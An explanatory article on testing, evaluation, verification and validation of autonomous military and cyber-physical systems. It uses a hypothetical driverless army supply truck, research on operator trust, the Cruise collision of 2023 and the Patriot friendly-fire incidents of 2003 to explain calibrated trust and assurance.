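# Trust and Assurance in Autonomous Systems: Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation for Military and Cyber-Physical Use

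## What do trust, trustworthiness and assurance mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal, even in situations its makers did not script. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, undersea survey vehicles and some weapons. Before such a machine is used, someone with authority has to decide that it is fit for the job, and a sound decision needs evidence of how the machine will behave. Engineers call the work of producing that evidence test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. A system is assured when the evidence gives the deciding authority enough well-founded confidence to permit a stated use.

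Evidence that an autonomous system is trustworthy can be harder to produce than the system itself. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, David Tate (2021) compared this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry. Tate, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, expected a hard choice for the foreseeable future between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and using them only as far as the evidence allows.

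Much of the writing on the problem comes from the US Department of Defense, which now goes by Department of War. The new name rests on an executive order, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). Cole (2026) reported in *Competing defense bills emerge* that both chambers of Congress left the name out of their final defence bills in December 2026. The legal name therefore remains "Department of Defense", which is also the name on the testing documents.

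### A driverless supply truck

A hypothetical driverless supply truck at an army depot helps explain these terms. The truck follows a fixed route through the depot and then along a short stretch of public road, at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour). Its cameras feed a neural network that detects people, and other software uses the network's output to control the brakes and steering. A soldier in a control room monitors the truck and can stop it. If the network detects a pedestrian half a second late, the truck has five metres less in which to stop.

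Three parties must each make a decision about this truck. The developer, a vehicle company, must decide whether the truck is ready to hand over, and may be liable for what happens next. The user is an army transport battalion, whose commander must decide whether to send the truck out with nobody in the cab, and in what conditions. The regulator, the civil road authority, has no jurisdiction inside the depot but must decide whether to allow the truck onto the public stretch of road.

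### Automation, autonomy and learned parts

An autonomous system differs from an automatic one in how much of its behaviour someone specified beforehand. A depot shuttle that ran on rails and stopped at set points for set times would be automatic, because its makers could list everything it would ever do. The truck also follows a fixed route, but nobody can write such a list for it, because it may meet a pallet across the lane, a mechanic crouching behind a trailer, or cyclists on the public road.

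The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It excludes "automatic systems without complex rules" and automated aids for vehicles that people drive. "Complex" is a matter of degree, so the boundary is blurry. It is probably more useful for a tester to ask whether anyone could run through all the situations the machine will meet, as someone could for the shuttle.

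Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to carry out that task. A vehicle could drive itself using hand-written rules, with nothing learned from data. The distinction affects what testers measure. They test the truck's network by counting how often it finds the people in a set of images, but a good score doesn't show that the truck will deliver its supplies without hurting anyone, so they must test the whole truck for that.

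A vehicle's degree of autonomy can vary while it operates. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over at roadworks, where a remote operator steers it through. Testers of such a vehicle have to examine the handovers between vehicle and operator as well as the driving.

The truck is a cyber-physical system, meaning one in which software senses and moves things in the physical world. Not every autonomous system is cyber-physical. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) uses "autonomous system" broadly enough to include chatbots and insurance-pricing models. In a cyber-physical system, software and hardware faults combine. A slightly slow network and worn brake pads may each be harmless alone, but together they can kill someone. Testers therefore cannot establish that the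 truck is safe by testing the software and the vehicle separately. The problem is spreading through military equipment. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes weapons as increasingly cyber-physical.

The people-detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data, in this case pictures of depots and roads in which someone has marked the people. No line of code defines what a person looks like. An inspector can read a hand-written braking rule and see what it will do at a given distance, but can learn almost nothing from the network's millions of numbers about how it will respond to a man in a rain cape. The truck's network is at least frozen, meaning its training ended before delivery. If it kept learning in use, it could drift away from the version the testers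 examined.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. In *Developing AI Trust*, a review for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and over 60 proposed scales for measuring it. By their own definition, a person who trusts a machine gives it power over some of their goals, believing they could not have done better alone, and becomes vulnerable by doing so. The soldier in the control room who looks away from the screen trusts the truck in this sense, perhaps for good reasons or perhaps because it is the end of a long shift.

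Trustworthiness is what would make the soldier right. It is a property of the system, and Tate breaks it into three conditions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. If people use the system correctly, it will dependably do its job well.
2. If people use the system correctly, it will dependably not do anything undesirable.
3. The people who are to work with the system will dependably use it correctly.

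Doing the job and avoiding harm are separate requirements. A truck that never left its bay would never hit anyone, but it would deliver nothing. The two requirements also need different evidence. A thousand punctual deliveries are strong evidence that the truck does its job, but little evidence about whether a rare failure could cause it to run someone over.

The requirement for correct use is the unusual one, because it rules out designs that work only if operators do things people cannot reliably do. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a task when they have nothing else to do in it, so the car is not trustworthy, however good its software is. The supply truck would be untrustworthy for the same reason if its safety depended on the soldier pressing a stop button within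 one second, six hours into a shift.

Chance and colleagues prefer a longer list of qualities, sorting those they found in the literature into eight groups: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, "regulatability" (how easily an outsider can check and understand the system) and ethics. They assess the system against standards and deliberately set the user's trust aside. Their list is more useful to an engineer who needs things to measure. But tired soldiers may still misuse a truck that has a usable control screen, and someone's life may depend on what they do. Tate's version seems the better guide on this point.

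If correct use is part of trustworthiness, then trustworthiness depends partly on training, staffing and habit, which the developer does not control. Tate accepts this consequence and, for related reasons, rejects the common idea that trust can be "built in". A developer cannot build in the reliance of a soldier they have never met, because that reliance takes trial and error with the people concerned.

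Trustworthiness also depends on the goals, the surroundings, the constraints and the level of risk, as Razin and Alexander stress. The truck may deserve full reliance in an empty depot on a dry night but very little on a public road in fog.

### Trusted but untrustworthy, trustworthy but unassured

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, and trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, so either can exist without the other. Razin and Alexander report that in early 2022 the public trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop safe autonomous vehicles. By mid-2023 US records showed more than 700 crashes involving automated driving features, and Razin and Alexander think over-trust was the likely cause. A crash count doesn't show what the drivers believed, and without the miles driven it shows little about how dangerous the cars were. The case is therefore only suggestive,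 but it does show that a company's reputation is poor evidence about its cars.

Trust can even rise without any change to the machine. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This might have persuaded a nervous passenger, but Tate points out that it was irrelevant to regulators.

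A more troubling case is software that helps doctors read medical images. In controlled experiments, it helped them identify cancers better. According to Tate, in ordinary clinical practice costs went up, detection rates did not improve, and some patients fared worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Hospitals that bought the software because of the experiments had a respectable reason to trust it, but their evidence did not come from the ordinary practice in which they would use it.

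The early bridges show the opposite failure. Some of them must have been sound, though nobody could demonstrate it. The supply truck could be in the same position. Even if it would run for twenty years without hitting anyone, the road authority could not know that on the day of the application, and would be right to refuse with only a few weeks of trial runs as evidence. The truck would then be trustworthy but unassured, and the battalion would lose the use of a good machine.

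### What assurance adds

Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. This depends on whose confidence counts, how much confidence they require given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies in each context.

All three can change while the truck stays the same. Suppose the developer's trial runs were all in daylight and dry weather on a closed lane. The battalion commander can fence off the depot lane to keep people out, and so may find these trials sufficient for daytime runs there in dry weather. The road authority cannot fence off the public, so it requires more confidence, and trials on a closed lane justify less confidence about a road with children on it. The truck is then assured for those runs on the depot lane but not for the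 public road. The term "assured" is therefore meaningful only when the use and the authority are named.

The word "justified" excludes confidence based on publicity, but justified confidence can still be wrong, because good evidence can mislead, as it did with the medical software. Another weakness of the definition is that the authority decides how much confidence is enough, by weighing risks against benefits as it perceives them. A commander whose forward troops are running out of ammunition may reasonably accept weaker evidence than in peacetime, so under this definition the truck could become assured overnight without becoming any safer. That is tolerable only if the authority states openly what it is accepting and why. It can do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links the evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

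The soldier in the control room has to decide when to intervene, and a permit does not help with that decision. The aim is for the soldier to have calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more or less depending on how well it performs in the situation at hand.

### The four activities in TEVV, and two stages of testing

TEVV produces the evidence that assurance is based on. Its four terms overlap in everyday use, and the clearest attempt to separate them is the *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an AI standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

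Evaluation is the umbrella term there, and means determining, by a defined and documented method, how far something meets a set of criteria. The battalion evaluates three rival trucks when it compares them using repair records, interviews with soldiers and trial runs. Testing is one method of evaluation. It uses a strictly specified and repeatable procedure to measure a specific characteristic. For example, the battalion could test a truck by rolling a dummy into its path 200 times from the same spot and recording how often the truck stops short of it.

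Two goals of evaluation are verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that both the system and the specification serve the real purpose. Suppose the specification requires the network to detect a standing adult 30 metres ahead, a distance the truck covers in three seconds. Engineers test it with adults of every height, in every kind of clothing, and the network detects them each time, so verification has gone well. But the mechanics in this depot spend half the day kneeling beside vehicles, and the network misses kneeling people. Validation fails because the specification covers only standing adults.

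The example also shows why a developer cannot validate alone. As NIST notes, validation needs knowledge of the user and the setting in a way that verification does not. Verification has a requirement of its own, since somebody must first write down what trustworthy behaviour would be, and Chance and colleagues count that among the hard parts for autonomous systems. (Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model of a system has a precisely stated property, is one special form of verification. Most verification is humbler than that.)

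The vocabulary has not settled. When NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for public comment in August 2026, the first thing it asked about was the definition of these same four terms.

Armed forces also divide the work by stage. According to GAO, contractors and the government carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a system's design before initial production or deployment. Before full-rate production, the government alone conducts operational testing to judge whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. In developmental testing, engineers might run the truck on a closed track, discover that the network fails to detect people against a low sun, retrain it and repeat the trial. They would test the network by itself first and then inside the truck, much as aircraft makers test flight controls on the ground and then in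 flight.

For operational testing, the battalion's own soldiers load the truck and send it out for some weeks, at night and in the rain, while the testers watch the soldiers as closely as the vehicle. Razin and Alexander insist that operational testing must include a system's operators. Soldiers will be the ones using the truck, and one who joined the battalion last week may not know to wipe the mud off the left-hand camera before every run, as a company engineer does.

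## Why do developers, users and regulators judge the same system differently?

An engineer who has watched the supply truck complete hundreds of runs on a closed track may believe it is ready, while the battalion commander and the road authority may refuse it in good faith. Sometimes one of them is wrong. But they can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake, because they stand to lose different things, have seen different evidence and will answer for different failures.

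People who agree on a system's risk can still judge it differently because they have different stakes in it. Suppose everyone agrees that a self-driving military delivery truck, which uses a public road for part of its route, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in its first year. The developer expects to earn $2 million from the contract and to lose $100 million in damages and orders if there is an injury. Its expected loss is therefore $100,000, so on these figures it should hand the truck over. A woman who cycles to work on that road gains nothing from the deliveries and could be killed. She has no reason to accept any risk from the truck unless it would replace a soldier who drives less safely.

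### What each party can lose, and what it can see

In practice the parties also disagree about the probability, because they see different evidence. The developer sees the most, including the training images, the logs, and the record of every failed run and repair, and it usually bases its judgment on its own test results. It also loses money every month the truck sits in the yard, so it has a motive to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

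The army's procurement office, which buys the truck, risks wasting public money and tying the army to one supplier for years. It sees demonstrations, the supplier's reports and whatever else the contract requires the supplier to provide. It should want a trial on data the supplier has never had. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the White House budget office tells US agencies to do roughly this. Agencies should test an AI product before awarding the contract, and any independent evaluation should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the conditions of use.

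The battalion commander could lose soldiers to the truck, or lose a battle for lack of ammunition, and is responsible for both. Commanders rarely see raw results. They get a briefing, where a "passed" result may leave out the conditions nobody tested. A few weeks of trials at the commander's own depot, with the battalion's own soldiers, would probably count for more than a long report from the developer's test track.

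If an autonomous truck has an accident, the soldier in the control room may be the first person blamed, and a mechanic in the yard may be the first person hit. Both will see more of the truck's everyday behaviour than the developer does, but almost nothing of what causes it. Months of uneventful runs will lead them to trust the truck, sometimes too much, and so will a good explanation whenever it does something odd.

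Officials at the road authority have lopsided incentives, because everyone will know if they approve a truck that kills a child, but no one will ever find out that a truck they rejected would have hurt nobody. They also depend heavily on what the developer sends them, so they need evidence that an outsider can check.

Members of the public see little except news reports, often about crashes. Few can weigh test results, so it makes sense for them to ask who is in control. In ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), 53 per cent of Americans said that a human should "definitely" have to approve before an AI-powered military system can kill a target, and another 20 per cent said "probably". ARI, an advocacy group, published the poll of 2,200 adults during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over such limits, which may have sharpened opinions.

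Public support for AI weapons also depends on whether a rival is believed to be developing them, which may be a reason to want them but is not evidence that they work well. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed if another country was believed to be working on them. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review for King's College London and its partner universities, cites older US research in which opposition fell by nearly 20 percentage points under the same condition.

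### Who is responsible once the driver has gone

A lorry driver who sees a football roll out between two parked vehicles will slow down, because a child may be running after it. The lorry's designers didn't have to plan for that. If the army removes the driver, someone at the vehicle company must have anticipated the situation months earlier, or the training data must happen to cover it. Otherwise the battalion will discover the omission when the vehicle is already on the road.

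According to the Department of Defense, autonomy shifts much of the responsibility for safety from the people who use a machine to those who design, build and test it. Drivers take years to learn how to avoid a vehicle's dangers, and designers now have to build that knowledge into the machine. Someone testing an ordinary lorry can report that it pulls slightly to the left under braking and reasonably expect drivers to cope, but with a driverless lorry there is no driver to handle the remaining problems. Testers may also have to start work before anyone fully understands the hazards, so they run some of the risk themselves. Participants surveyed at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems rated safety the most critical challenge.

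The soldier in the control room does only part of the driver's job. The department lists remote, time-lagged and nontechnical oversight among the factors that make safety harder to achieve, and the soldier's oversight could easily be all three. The vehicle keeps moving during any video delay, which leaves less distance to stop once the soldier begins to react.

Responsibility therefore moves towards people who may be hundreds of miles away when something goes wrong, though the commander may still answer to the law and the army. The department acknowledges that it is uncertain who is accountable for what such systems do. If the truck kills a mechanic, the commander who sent it out, the soldier who was watching it, the testers who passed it and the engineer who chose its training images can each point to someone else. A commander who expects to face an inquiry but cannot inspect the network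 has good reason to demand more evidence than the engineer thinks necessary.

### Evidence that the buyer does not own

Contracts may limit the evidence that buyers can get. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies and interviewed officials at those four and the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five said it was hard to settle who owned the data and the intellectual property (the legal rights over things such as software and designs). GAO did not choose the purchases to be representative, and its account comes mainly from buyers, but the examples show how the problem arises.

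Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. They did not obtain certain data rights when they awarded the contract, and later found they could not share the system's outputs with other federal and state bodies. On another FEMA project, officials were short of time and used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. Its terms did not let them require the vendor to run tests after the award.

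The military had similar trouble with Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. To get the capability quickly, the department first funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They later held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff on data rights, and still wanted more training. Even the licence to run the software can be expensive. For an AI targeting aid for a combat vehicle, the Army received proposals that included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. It rejected an offer that would have come to more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

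The Department of Defense warns its testers to expect vendors to call key data proprietary and refuse to share them with independent government evaluators. A company's labelled images may be its most valuable possession, and a competitor could use them to build a rival truck. If the supply truck's developer withheld its training images, the army could still photograph its own mechanics and measure how many of them the network missed. But it could not find out whether the training images had included any kneeling people, so it would have to guess what else the network might miss. The developer might know what the images included and consider the army's remaining doubts excessive.

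### A high score on the track and a low one at the depot

Some of this distrust is warranted even if the developer reports every result truthfully, because a learned component can do well in the conditions it was trained for and badly elsewhere. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to make errors on images from regions outside its training data. According to GAO, they passed such observations to the vendor but kept no record of them, so colleagues elsewhere in the country who used the same contract might never have heard of the problem. FEMA renewed the contract for another year but had retired the system by February 2026.

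A developer and a user can honestly arrive at different detection rates for the same system if they run it in different conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the truck's network detects 99 per cent of people in dry daylight but only 80 per cent in rain at dusk. Dry daylight makes up 95 per cent of the developer's test images and rain at dusk the other 5 per cent, so the overall score is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 80, or about 98 per cent. The battalion makes half its runs in dry daylight and half in rain at dusk. If it meets people equally often in both conditions, the network detects 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 80, or 89.5 per cent of them.

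The network misses about two people in a hundred in the developer's test and more than ten in a hundred in the battalion's use. Both calculations are correct and nobody has cheated, but a commander who saw only the developer's detection rate of 98 per cent would be badly misinformed, and would be right to ask for a separate score for each condition.

### What surveys and interviews show about distrust in the armed forces

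There is limited evidence about what soldiers think of autonomous systems. Krause judged trust in these systems among the armed forces to be "underdeveloped", but based this on published material, mostly policy papers and reports, rather than new interviews. Krause also describes the subject as significantly under-researched, so the judgment is closer to an informed impression than a measurement. The main exception Krause found was a 2020 survey of Australian officer cadets, who ranked 13 considerations. Worries about safety and accurate targeting lowered their trust. Savings in operating costs, which senior officials often advertise, did not seem to matter much to them.

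For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) held ten one-hour online interviews with people from British defence and security, including a helicopter pilot, an army major with combat experience, a designer of autonomous submarines and several human-factors specialists. They sorted the answers into three attitudes. Some interviewees would hand over control completely once they thought a system reliable, or once a superior vouched for it. Others gave it provisional trust, which rose or fell with each encounter. The third attitude was to trust the system only as far as one could understand it and take back control. Less senior people in the land forces tended towards complete trust, and pilots towards keeping control.

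With ten interviewees, that pattern of rank and service is only suggestive. Quotations from the army major illustrate all three attitudes, so the attitudes probably describe moods or situations as much as types of people. The reasons people gave are more useful. The helicopter pilot said he lost trust when a system did something unexpected and he couldn't work out why, because he didn't know whether it would happen again. His reasoning is sound, because if an engineer could tell him that the fault occurs only in severe cold, he could go on relying on the system in summer, whereas without an explanation he has to assume it might happen on any flight.

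Technical knowledge did not always prevent the opposite mistake. A software engineer who works with underwater vehicles admitted to treating them like sheepdogs with some basic intuition, despite knowing how they are programmed. Another interviewee, with a background in software and test engineering, said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs. A table of detection rates might therefore satisfy the road authority but be meaningless to the soldier in the control room.

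Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, measured how much particular features matter to senior officers. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine randomly assembled descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war, and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust changed with the description as follows:

- It was 0.70 when the technology had the highest precision on offer, and 0.59 when it had the lowest.
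- It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous.
- It fell to 0.47 when the risk to civilians was greatest.

The officers also trusted shared control more than purely manual operation, so this was not a general dislike of machines. International regulation raised their trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it by about as much. Adoption of the technology by adversaries had no clear effect on their trust, although it does affect whether the public supports developing such weapons. Lushenko wrote in an article for the Modern War Institute that the sample was nearly a hundred officers and did not represent the US military. The officers were also rating imaginary systems whose precision the survey stated as fact, whereas a real commander would first have to find out whether the stated precision was true.

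A newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), examined whether telling people how thoroughly an adviser has been tested changes their decisions. In it, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for the task, and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from the "tested" advisers and 4.6 per cent of the time after advice from the others. In a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education in nine countries, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

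Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, perhaps because of their training. The comparison is loose, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. A more serious problem is that the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "tested" advisers were no more likely to be right than the others. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is a good habit only if somebody has checked that the claim is true.

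### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Regulators often have to rely on what developers tell them about a system. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Local News Matters (2024) reported that the taxi ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic may be sensible after a side impact, but here it caused a second accident because the woman was under the car.

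In early messages to some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). In meetings with officials, its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* describes how transmission problems kept regulators from seeing the car drag the woman, which the staff did not mention. Cruise then left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, though a later report to the same agency included it, as Smith (2024) noted. Regulators therefore had to make their first decisions without a plain statement of what the car had done.

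California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, according to a summary by Luu. Cruise temporarily stopped all operations and later paid $112,500 to settle a state commission's allegations of a cover-up (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In November 2024, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine on a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise accepted responsibility under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors normally drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms.

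It is still debatable how deliberate the omission was. A law firm that Cruise hired had concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead, but Smith pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. A company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't establish what each employee was thinking. It still seems better evidence than the law firm's report, because it went against the company's interest.

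Whatever the motive, Cruise had the full video, and the regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what was in it. Once they learned of the omission, they had reason to doubt the company's other reports, including any that were accurate. A prosecutor said in Claims Journal (2024) that companies that want to share public roads "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators".

### What caution costs

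Developers can reply that refusing a system can also harm people. If the supply truck stays in its bay while a forward unit runs short of ammunition, soldiers will have to drive the route themselves, perhaps under fire. The fair comparison is with those drivers, who are not perfectly safe. The Department of Defense says accidents with its existing systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators.

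People can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Department of Defense gives its testers a harder case. Commanders want an autonomous system for an upcoming combat operation. The system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already misbehaved several times, but deploying it immediately could save lives. The department asks whether anyone could ethically use the system, but does not answer the question.

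The developers are right that delay can do harm, but how much harm depends on facts that may be missing. Suppose human drivers injure two people a year on the depot route, and the developer estimates that the truck would injure one. If the estimate is correct, each year of delay results in one more injury. But if the evidence is compatible with anything from zero to six injuries a year, approving the truck now could prevent two injuries a year or add four. The developer needs better evidence to show that caution is excessive, and the road authority was asking for that evidence. A commander in battle may have no time to wait for it, but soldiers at a peacetime depot can keep driving while the trials continue.

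Moving too fast can also leave later missions without autonomous systems. The department warns that a prominent unsafe operation, or even an unsafe test, may lead people to reject autonomous systems they need. When Cruise halted its operations, it took all its taxis out of service, including those that had never hurt anyone.

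## When do operators rely on a system too much or too little?

The soldier who watches the supply truck relies on it too little if they stop it for every shadow, which leaves the battalion with few deliveries. They rely on it too much if they would never stop it, in which case having someone at the screen serves little purpose.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the usual names for these errors. Misuse means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, and disuse means relying on it less than its performance warrants. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who supervise it.

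In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) wrote that operators should aim for trust that is calibrated, meaning it matches what the system can do, and that has resolution, meaning it changes when the system's performance changes. An operator who trusts a machine moderately in all conditions may have the right level of trust on average but the wrong level in each condition.

Suppose a detector on the depot's fence cameras tells the soldier whether each image shows a person. The detector is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent at dusk. Without it, the soldier is right 85 per cent of the time in either light. Half the images are taken by day and half at dusk.

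| How the soldier uses the detector | Right by day | Right at dusk | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on it | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Never relies on it | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Relies on it only by day | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Over 1,000 images, the soldier makes 175 mistakes by always relying on the detector, 150 by ignoring it and 100 by relying on the same detector only by day. If fewer than 40 per cent of the images were taken at dusk, always relying on it would lead to fewer mistakes than ignoring it, but relying on it only by day would still lead to the fewest. To rely on it only by day, the soldier has to know that the detector gets worse at dusk and notice when dusk has come.

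Relying on a system too little (disuse) can be as deadly as relying on it too much (misuse). In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten American sailors died. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how the captain had got used to running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated functions. His distrust was reasonable, but it left the ship without protections it needed.

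It can be hard to tell whether a crew distrusted a machine or misread it. Ding attributes the USS *Vincennes* crew's error more to the display than to distrust. The system had correct data showing that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but it did not show how fast altitude was changing, so controllers had to work that out in their heads or on paper. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, and trusting the system more would not have corrected a misreading.

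### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them and its missiles shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Hawley is an Army psychologist who has studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, and his early work suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. But the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble,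 and says he "got nowhere" with the argument.

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Patriot units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a coded signal, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

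The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had no codes for a second friend-or-foe mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

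Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode the first ready launcher would fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

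### What the inquiries found

US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The F/A-18 inquiry, by contrast, traced the pilot's death to operators at two Patriot batteries, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the shot after launch. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

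Razin and Alexander say that in both cases the operators had time to examine the tracks and call off the engagement. But the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That minute may be too short for an operator who has had nothing to do for hours, cannot see the wider air traffic and has learned not to question the screen.

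That general asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into this position. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reported that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. The developers had not fully fixed the fault, and crew training did not include the warnings about it. That training consisted largely of what the official inquiries called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key posts. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quoted an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

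In *Machine Failing*, Ding examines how the Army bought the software. He argues that the contractor left soldiers' feedback until the design was nearly complete, too late to change the fundamentals. This mainly explains why the software was poor, while Hawley's findings explain why crews believed it anyway.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft. Testing before the war had little chance of revealing such a rare error. Razin and Alexander report that it included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated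 flights.

The crews' trust was well placed against the real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But like the soldier who relies on the fence detector at every hour, the crews trusted the software as much when the target might be an aircraft as when it was a ballistic missile. Nobody had taught them how the two cases differed.

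After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to get permission first, so the Army had gone from misuse to something close to disuse. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more missiles came.

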